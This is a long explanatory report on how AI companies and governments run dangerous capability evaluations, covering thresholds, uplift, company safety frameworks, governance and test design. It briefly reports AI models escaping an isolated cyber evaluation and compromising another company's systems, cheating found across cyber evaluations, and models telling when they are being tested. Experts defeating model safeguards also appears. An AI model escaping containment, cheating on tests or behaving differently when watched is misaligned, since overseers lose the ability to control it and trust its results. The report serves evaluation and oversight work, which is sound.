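# Dangerous capability evaluation programmes: structure, governance and the role of cleared experts

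## What these programmes are and how they began

A dangerous capability evaluation programme is an AI company's or government's standing arrangement for finding out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and for deciding what to do about it. Such programmes deal with the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from an industry body of leading developers, treats three abilities as central: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

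A dangerous capability evaluation programme includes the tests themselves and the work of choosing which harms to look for, stating in advance which results would be alarming, finding experts and secure computers, and acting on the results.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help cause severe harm, whether or not the model is inclined to use it. As a harmless example, suppose a school worries that pupils will use a chatbot to forge sick notes from their parents. Capability concerns whether the chatbot can produce a note that fools the school secretary. Propensity concerns whether it tends to produce one when a pupil asks. Risk concerns how many lessons the pupils will miss, which depends on how many of them want to skip class, whether they can access the chatbot, how reliably it refuses, and whether the secretary phones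 home.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for testing capability and propensity separately, and called the propensity tests "alignment evaluations". A model can have a dangerous capability without a harmful propensity, or the reverse. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the two cases with a model that obediently helps a malicious user and one that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful.

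Propensity is also much harder to establish. One convincing note proves that the chatbot can write one, but even a hundred refusals don't prove that it will refuse the next pupil, who may phrase the request differently. Similarly, a chatbot that says it doesn't object to being shut down has given little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity tests to be the hardest to build because they must give assurance across a huge variety of settings. As a cautious rule of thumb, they therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its training has gone wrong. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

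That rule deliberately leaves out most of what makes up risk, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that risk cannot be judged from test results alone, and that companies have little guidance on how to estimate it from them. Musheno, writing for CSIS, proposes tying capability to a particular actor. On this view, an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so the same model may matter a great deal to a well-equipped laboratory and hardly at all to a novice who has no materials. The worst-case rule is simpler to apply and errs on the side of caution, but it will flag more and more models as they improve, and companies will still have to work out who could use a flagged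 model to cause harm, and how.

### Five working terms

A threshold is a stated level of capability that triggers safeguards, review or limits on release. For example, the school might decide to phone every parent once the chatbot's notes fool the secretary half the time.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have. If 40% of pupils succeed with a search engine and old notes, and 50% succeed with the chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Early work by the British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, supports this objection. It found that language models sometimes coached users better than a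 web search could, but were also wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

In red teaming, people or software try to draw harmful behaviour or knowledge out of a model. The method is good at finding what is possible but weak at showing how much it matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises the exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and the write-ups for rarely establishing what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools. Other kinds of evaluation can have the same gap. When the AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits first studied whether language models could help novices with cyberattacks, they relied on experts' judgement and had no comparison with people working unaided, as the institute acknowledged.

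Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score may only mean that they did not try very hard. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its intermediate steps significantly improved its performance. Testers may also give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Because a score applies only to the set-up tested, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want every evaluation to specify the model's version and settings, the tools it had and any limit on queries.

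A safeguards-off model, which developers usually call "helpful-only", is a version with refusals and filters reduced or removed. Developers supply it so that testers can see the underlying capability, because when a model refuses a task, testers can't tell how well it could have done it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such versions among the ways to correct the tendency of most evaluations to underestimate the worst case.

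### The parts of a programme

Companies and governments organise the work differently, but the parts come in roughly this order:

1. Categories. Staff and domain experts (specialists in a field such as virology, nuclear security or computer security) work out how a model could plausibly contribute to severe harm, and choose which kinds of harm to test for. This is threat modelling.
2. Thresholds. For each category they state the level of capability that would call for action.
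3. Tests. Automated question sets are quick but shallow. Expert red teaming and studies of human uplift take longer and give stronger evidence.
4. People. The programme needs domain experts, often outside evaluators who did not build the model, and for some questions cleared experts, whom a government has authorised to handle classified information.
5. A secure place to test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.
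6. Review. An internal review body examines the results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from the people who develop it.
7. Decision. Someone with clear authority releases the model, adds safeguards, restricts access or holds the model back.
8. Report. The developer publishes results, usually in a document called a system card, and may tell governments more than it tells the public.

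The early steps constrain the later ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) moves from threat model to threshold to test, and adds that the test can detect when a threshold is crossed only if testers have done enough elicitation. If a company sets a threshold after seeing the score, the threshold is worth little because the company can set it just above that score.

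In practice the sequence also repeats. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models before a big training run, then test at intervals during the run and after release, because users discover new applications and developers keep updating the product. They thought a model could also need testing before the company used it internally, for instance to write code for its researchers.

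### Who does the work

No outsider can replace a company's own testers, who know how the model works and have fuller access to it than anyone else, but they are testing their employer's product. Outside evaluators bring independence, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. They also have little time. The British institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

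Governments hold information that companies do not, and they sometimes keep test results from developers. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, is involved in a new classified test of models' cyber abilities. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers may or may not learn how their models did. For nuclear and other weapons questions, CSIS proposes bringing in the Department of Energy and the national laboratories. Regulators mostly see a different kind of evidence, such as incident reports. Bengio and colleagues note that companies signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office.

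| Who | What they can see that the others cannot | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Company teams | The model's design, training data and internal workings, including versions still in training | Independence; sight of rivals' unreleased models |
| Contractors, such as Trail of Bits | How professionals in their own trade break a task into stages | Control over what the client does with the findings |
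| Non-profits, such as METR (formerly ARC Evals) | How models from different developers compare, with no product of their own to defend | Time, and access to the model's internals |
| Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Rival companies' models before release, alongside sensitive government information | Power over the release |
| Defence and nuclear agencies, such as the NSA and the US national laboratories | Classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations, and classified test results | Freedom to explain a result to people without clearance |
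| Regulators, such as the EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents from many companies | Early warning, since an incident report comes after the event |

Because of this division, a company that needs to know whether its model's answer to a nuclear question is correct may have nobody on its staff who is legally allowed to know.

### From a research proposal to government testing

This kind of testing began before there were programmes to run it. In early 2023 ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, to see whether the models could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves. Other testers tried GPT-4 on cybersecurity operations and buying certain chemicals.

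Shevlane and colleagues turned these experiments into a general proposal in May 2023, in "Model evaluation for extreme risks". They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and the Alignment Research Center, so the paper was close to a joint position of the people who would have to carry it out. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to political strategy and "situational awareness", which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Developers were to use the results in decisions about training, release and security, and to share them with outsiders. The paper suggested that, in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an external auditor or a regulator.

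They acknowledged the drawbacks. Someone could use published test questions to train a dangerous model. Developers could train models to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had engineered its cars to pass emissions tests. A good result could also lead to false confidence.

Companies acted first. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a framework. Its chief executive described the scheme that November in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), crediting the idea to the Alignment Research Center. Under its if-then structure, if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. The first serious threshold was the point at which experts judged that a model had become operationally useful for catastrophic CBRN misuse compared with what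 was already available, which is in effect a test of uplift.

Anthropic modelled the levels on laboratory biosafety levels. The original version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the upper AI levels described systems nobody had built, and the company would have to start acting on many provisions before it could specify the rest. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tied release and further development to risk levels and set up a Safety Advisory Group. Companies have since rewritten these frameworks.

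Governments became involved at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where eleven countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute. Britain launched its institute at the summit, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced an American counterpart under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British institute said early on that it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (AI Security Institute) repeats that the tests are not safety certificates and adds that some results are too sensitive to publish.

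The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, spread the company frameworks across the industry. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu, promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

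The written promise was strong, but it was voluntary. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and no outside body was responsible for ruling that a company had crossed one. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, an agreement that the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called a first.

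The United States turned towards classified testing on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA determines which models cross the threshold.

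## Choosing risk categories and thresholds

Before a company can test a model for dangerous capabilities, its staff have to describe a particular way someone could use the model to cause severe harm. They then choose thresholds and tests based on that description.

### From threat model to test

A threat model names an actor, the harm that the actor might cause, and the obstacle that currently prevents it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, can illustrate the steps:

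1. Threat model. The actor is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. The harm is a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The obstacle is expertise, since the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
2. Category. Anthropic puts this threat model beside a simpler one, in which people with basic technical training make weapons that already exist. Both belong to the category of chemical and biological weapons.
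3. Threshold. Staff turn the obstacle into a statement about the model. A model reaches the threshold if it can stand in for the missing specialist.
4. Test. Nobody can run the whole project as an experiment. Testers therefore have to choose safer tasks that depend on the same scarce expertise, and ask specialists how the model's help compares with their own.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses similar reasoning. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. They also set an "alert threshold", which should warn them if a model might reach the first threshold before its next full assessment.

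The last step is the weakest, because a model that answers every question a specialist finds easy might still fail at the rest of the specialist's job. Failing those questions does show that the model cannot replace the specialist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accepts that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

Companies also need a rule for deciding which threat models deserve a category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria:

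- Plausible: staff can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: they can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using older tools, such as those of 2021.
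- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly undo it.

OpenAI tracks three areas under these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It leaves nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list of "research categories". According to the later governance framework, part of the difficulty is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that a weapon-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Measurability is a sensible requirement for a testing programme, but it can exclude even severe harms if they are hard to study. A missing category therefore doesn't mean that the company thinks the harm is unlikely.

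### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI has two current documents. It last revised its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. That policy may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI (2026) published the second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December, and Google's version 3.1 dates from April 2026. The table covers the EU's code of practice through the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with it.

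| Document | Categories | Weapons threshold | Cyber threshold | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws, or runs novel attacks, by itself | Manipulation; any threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons |
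| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical | Tiers for manipulation; tiers for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Existing weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces scarce specialists | None | Cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons; manipulation |
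| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at that scale | The tasks a model would have to perform; the attacker, in the cyber threshold |
| EU code of practice, as OpenAI applies it | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Tiers written by the company | Tiers written by the company | A common level for comparing companies |

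The most surprising gap is in Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, so readers can't tell from it what level of hacking ability would oblige the company to act. Yet OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic explains that its policy isn't meant to be comprehensive and that other policies address other risks.

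OpenAI's two documents also differ in how much harm they count as severe, though they use nearly the same capability thresholds. For legal purposes, the company counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. Either the same capabilities can lead to both scales of harm, or one of the documents sets its thresholds in the wrong place.

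The companies also disagree about when AI has dangerously accelerated its own development. Under one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical, a model would have to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Google refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. If the rate of progress tripled, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not that OpenAI definition, and whether it met Google's would depend on how Google interpreted "substantially".

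Only Google has written a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls this threshold exploratory. OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the best tool for this risk, because influence campaigns are easier to catch by monitoring how people use a model.

### Absolute capability or uplift

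A company can base a threshold on what a model can do or on uplift, meaning how much the model helps people beyond what other tools can. OpenAI uses both kinds. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can perform certain tasks, regardless of what other tools exist. It reaches the High biological level if it helps novices more than the tools of 2021 could.

The argument for measuring uplift is that a model's help is dangerous only if people didn't already have it. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook may do well in an absolute test without making anyone more dangerous. But testers can measure absolute capability without recruiting a comparison group, so they can repeat the test on every new version.

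Absolute thresholds can also miss a danger, especially if they require the model to work alone. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this point about the High cyber level, which refers to "automating" attacks. A model might make human hackers much more productive well before it could replace them.

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI compares novices' results with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's is a world with only the best models of 2023. Because those models could give some help, Anthropic's comparison should produce a smaller uplift than Google's for the same model.

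All three companies sensibly keep the baseline fixed, since a moving one would hide gains that build up over several models. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises the figure by five percentage points. Testers who compare each model only with its predecessor will never find an uplift of more than five points. After eight models, however, half of all novices can do the task, an uplift of 40 points over 2021.

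The drawback is that the conditions of 2021 become harder to recreate over time. Search engines now return answers written by AI, so a comparison group with ordinary internet access has help that wasn't available then.

A company can also consider marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that already posed by its rivals' models. Google may take into account that a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own may add little danger. That is often true, but every company can make the same argument about the others, so the total risk can keep growing while each contribution looks small.

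Anthropic requires its reports to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even if its own contribution to that risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. This seems the better arrangement because a company should admit that its model is dangerous before releasing it, even if similar releases by others may be a good reason to go ahead.

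### A novice or a skilled team

A threshold for novices concerns many people. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. If a model could give such people a specialist's skills, many more of them could attempt an attack. OpenAI says it fears this would make terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical threats more likely and more frequent. Novices are also comparatively easy to recruit for a study.

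The argument for assuming a skilled team is that it can do more than a novice with the same help. A novice with excellent instructions may still lack money, equipment and practical experience, whereas a well-funded group may lack only one specialist and could be seeking a far worse weapon. OpenAI's Critical biological level, which concerns experts and new threats, refers to possible deaths in the millions.

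Testing how much a model helps skilled teams is much harder than testing how much it helps novices. If only a few hundred people have the relevant expertise, few can serve as judges, and some of what they know may be classified. Testers will probably have firmer evidence about novices, even where they are more worried about skilled teams.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for skilled actors more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In February 2026 its policy referred instead to significant help for groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under a revision in May, a model has to replace a scarce specialist to reach the threshold, which is more demanding than giving significant help, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19 in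 its consequences. The first change raises the threshold and the second lowers it, so it isn't obvious whether the policy became stricter.

The choice of actor also affects how carefully a company guards the model. Google recommends a moderate level of security for models that reach its CBRN threshold, partly because the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That argument would not hold if Google had chosen a state weapons programme as its actor.

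A programme needs both kinds of threshold. A model will usually reach the novice threshold first, because it will be able to teach known material before it can replace a leading specialist. But a company that tests only whether a model helps novices could miss the help it gives to the smaller group of people capable of the worst harm.

### Fixed triggers or an overall argument

Anthropic's original if-then policy relied on fixed triggers. The alternative is to weigh all the evidence when a decision is needed and argue that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic moved most of the way to this second approach when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026.

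Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the previous version's capability thresholds but no longer makes training and release conditional on adequate safeguards. For each threshold, it lists Anthropic's own plans and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should provide a "strong argument", for instance that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to carry out its own plans, but it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself. It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

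Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's other reason was that nobody knew enough to write good triggers. In 2024 it had already dropped a required margin between the models it tested and the threshold, because the science of evaluation could not support such precise predictions. It later concluded that lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

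Both reasons have some force, but the change weakens the policy where a fixed trigger is useful. A company that sets a trigger early decides what it will do before it has an expensive model waiting for release. If it waits, it must judge its own argument under commercial pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly, and recommended that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Until a third party has that power, Anthropic judges its own arguments. The change may also matter beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

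Critics can still find specific claims to examine in an overall argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. An outsider can reject one claim and trace how that affects the others.

The threshold for automated AI research soon caused problems for the new approach. Anthropic considers it met if AI doubles the rate of progress. In the company's illustration, if a year of progress at the ordinary rate is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double that rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

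The non-profit METR then examined the evidence, including a private version of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) states that the public report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

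This episode supports each side in part. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to justify stopping or continuing development over the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR's view that the threshold might have been crossed while the risk stayed low also suggests that a trigger alone is a poor guide to danger. But Anthropic based its determination on forecasts, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of them. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check Anthropic's argument.

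Anthropic still acted when it no longer had a fixed trigger. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, so customers and rivals could not have predicted the pause from the policy and cannot tell from it when the pause should end.

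Fixed triggers offer less certainty than they seem, because the company that wrote them can rewrite them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cites the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards during training. The old text may well have needed revision, but a company that revises a rule just as it starts to constrain it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the rule was ever firm.

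A better compromise is to fix in advance when external review is required, but leave the choice of safeguards open to argument. Anthropic's policy already has one such rule. If a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must examine a fuller version of the report.

### Reading OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold

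Even a fixed trigger needs interpretation. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold contains two conditions joined by "or", so a model has to meet only one.

The first concerns "zero-day" exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. With the help of tools, the model must find such flaws and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

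Each part of the threshold requires its own evidence. The exploits must work, so a list of suspected flaws isn't enough. The model must develop them for many systems, and a run doesn't count if an engineer helped it past a dead end. Testers would need real software that they could run in isolation, confirmation that the flaws were new, and a full log of the model's actions. They would still have to decide how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened". "All severity levels" could mean either that the model's discoveries include some of the most serious flaws or that it can find flaws of every severity in each system.

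The second condition is that the model, given only a general goal, devises a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carries it out from beginning to end. The term "real-world" appears only in the first condition, so a realistic simulated network might be enough here. Testers would need to show what instructions the model received and that it completed every stage. Experienced security specialists would have to compare its strategy with known attacks.

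The second condition's novelty requirement is awkward because it excludes a model that breaks into a well-defended network by familiar methods, even though the network's owner would be no better off. OpenAI says novel operations are the most serious threat because they are scarce and unpredictable. That may be true of human attackers, whose skill and time are limited. But a model that could repeat familiar methods against thousands of hardened targets might do more damage than a model with a single original idea, and OpenAI would place the first model only at the High level.

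After OpenAI published this wording in 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical threshold "extremely high". In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had met the threshold, which it paraphrased as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This paraphrase corresponds to the first condition but is somewhat looser, because it doesn't mention severity levels and would allow a person to guide a few steps.

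The standard of proof matters as much as the wording. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability, and in September that it believed the model had it. Poor tests make a company more cautious if it must act whenever it cannot rule out a capability, but let it carry on if it acts only once it is convinced. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold merely because it couldn't rule this out, but it describes doing so "out of an abundance of caution", not because a rule required it.

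## Designing the tests and judging a low score

Most programmes start with cheap tests, which are enough to rule out dangerous capabilities in a weak model, and pay for better evidence only when a model scores well on them.

### From question sets to studies with people

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first compare a new model with older ones. If the comparison doesn't settle the matter, they test for a "bottleneck", a skill whose absence, specialists believe, currently keeps people from causing severe harm. If the model seems able to supply every such skill, developers simulate a large part of the threat and measure how much the model helps. In practice, a programme uses five kinds of test.

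| Test | Main costs | What it can show | Result that justifies the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Writing good questions; running them is cheap | Whether the model has the relevant knowledge | The model scores above older models that developers judged safe without safeguards |
| Multi-step task, with the model working as an agent | Computing time, a secure environment, staff to read long records | Whether the model can apply its knowledge without a person guiding it | The model completes steps that specialists consider a bottleneck |
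| Expert red teaming | Specialists' time | Whether a determined expert can get correct and specific help | Specialists find help that would matter to the actor in the threat model |
| Comparison with expert scores | Paying specialists to take the same test | How good the model's performance is by human standards | The model matches or beats specialists at a bottleneck |
| Study with people | Months of work, recruits, an ethics board's approval, sometimes a laboratory | Whether people do better with the model than without it | The internal review body takes over |

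Developers also run these tests in parallel or out of order, as the Forum acknowledges. An early study with people can be worthwhile when it is unclear whether the supposed bottleneck is what stops them.

For the chatbot that forges sick notes, a question set might include a question about which details a doctor's letter normally contains. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes two sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on chemistry or biology. The institute keeps them private because the answers could otherwise end up in a model's training data. The Forum also advises testing the same knowledge with several wordings, because a model may fail with one and succeed with another.

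A computer can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but testers often use another language model to judge open-ended ones, which introduces its own errors. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with three human specialists. The judge ranked the material in roughly the same order as the specialists, but scored it about 18 points higher on one 100-point scale and 24 points higher on another. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. If a company set its threshold at 60 points, a model could cross it when marked by the judge but not when marked by the specialists.

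In an agent task, the model has tools, such as a web browser, and works through several steps by itself. To forge a sick note, it might have to find the name of a local doctor, write the letter, notice that the date falls on a Sunday and correct it. AISI also uses an intermediate kind of test, in which a model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure and automated graders score them out of ten. A score below five means something essential is missing. The institute tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

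Evaluators have to read the records of agent tasks, because a run may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a review of 6,390 records that found refusals and faulty use of tools. AISI also once set up a cyber test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, so a score of zero would have been no evidence that a model lacked the skill. High scores need checking too. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

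Expert red teamers can follow up an unexpected answer, which a fixed test cannot do. They can also tell whether the answer is correct, which matters because a model may readily answer a dangerous question and get it wrong. The expert time required varies widely. When AISI tested two models released six months apart, experts needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's.

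A raw score also means little without a human comparison. A model score of 45% would beat the specialists' 38% on the institute's biology questions but fall slightly short of their 48% on its chemistry questions. Such comparisons are expensive, so testers limit how many they make. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the difficulty of a cyber task by the time an expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

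A study with people comes last because it is slow, but it is the only one of the five that measures uplift directly. In one such study, AISI found that non-experts with access to models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet.

### Getting the model's best performance

Testers usually ask for a version of the model without safeguards. If they have only the public version, they need to separate the tasks it refused from those it tried and failed, because counting refusals as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

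Tools and instructions can make a large difference to a model's score. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and software around one model, and its score on cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up could also match an ordinary one with about 13% as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). On a public test of software engineering, the newest models in a basic set-up have historically scored lower than the previous generation's best agents. Testers who use a basic set-up could therefore wrongly conclude that a new model is less dangerous than its predecessor.

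Allowing more attempts also raises the chance of success. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. How much that matters depends on the harm. A hacker can often see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, so for cyber tasks it makes sense to count the best of many attempts. A novice with ten sets of laboratory instructions may have no idea which is right, so the typical attempt may be a better guide when testing advice to novices.

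Testers also limit how much computing a model can use on each attempt. The AI Security Institute says limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and that they used to matter less because many models soon got stuck anyway. Newer models make better use of extra computing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and warn that a low score may reflect the test's limit rather than the model's ability. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A single score doesn't show how much computing the testers allowed, as the institute argues in *More compute, more capability*. A graph of success against computing would at least show whether the model was still improving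 when the testers stopped it.

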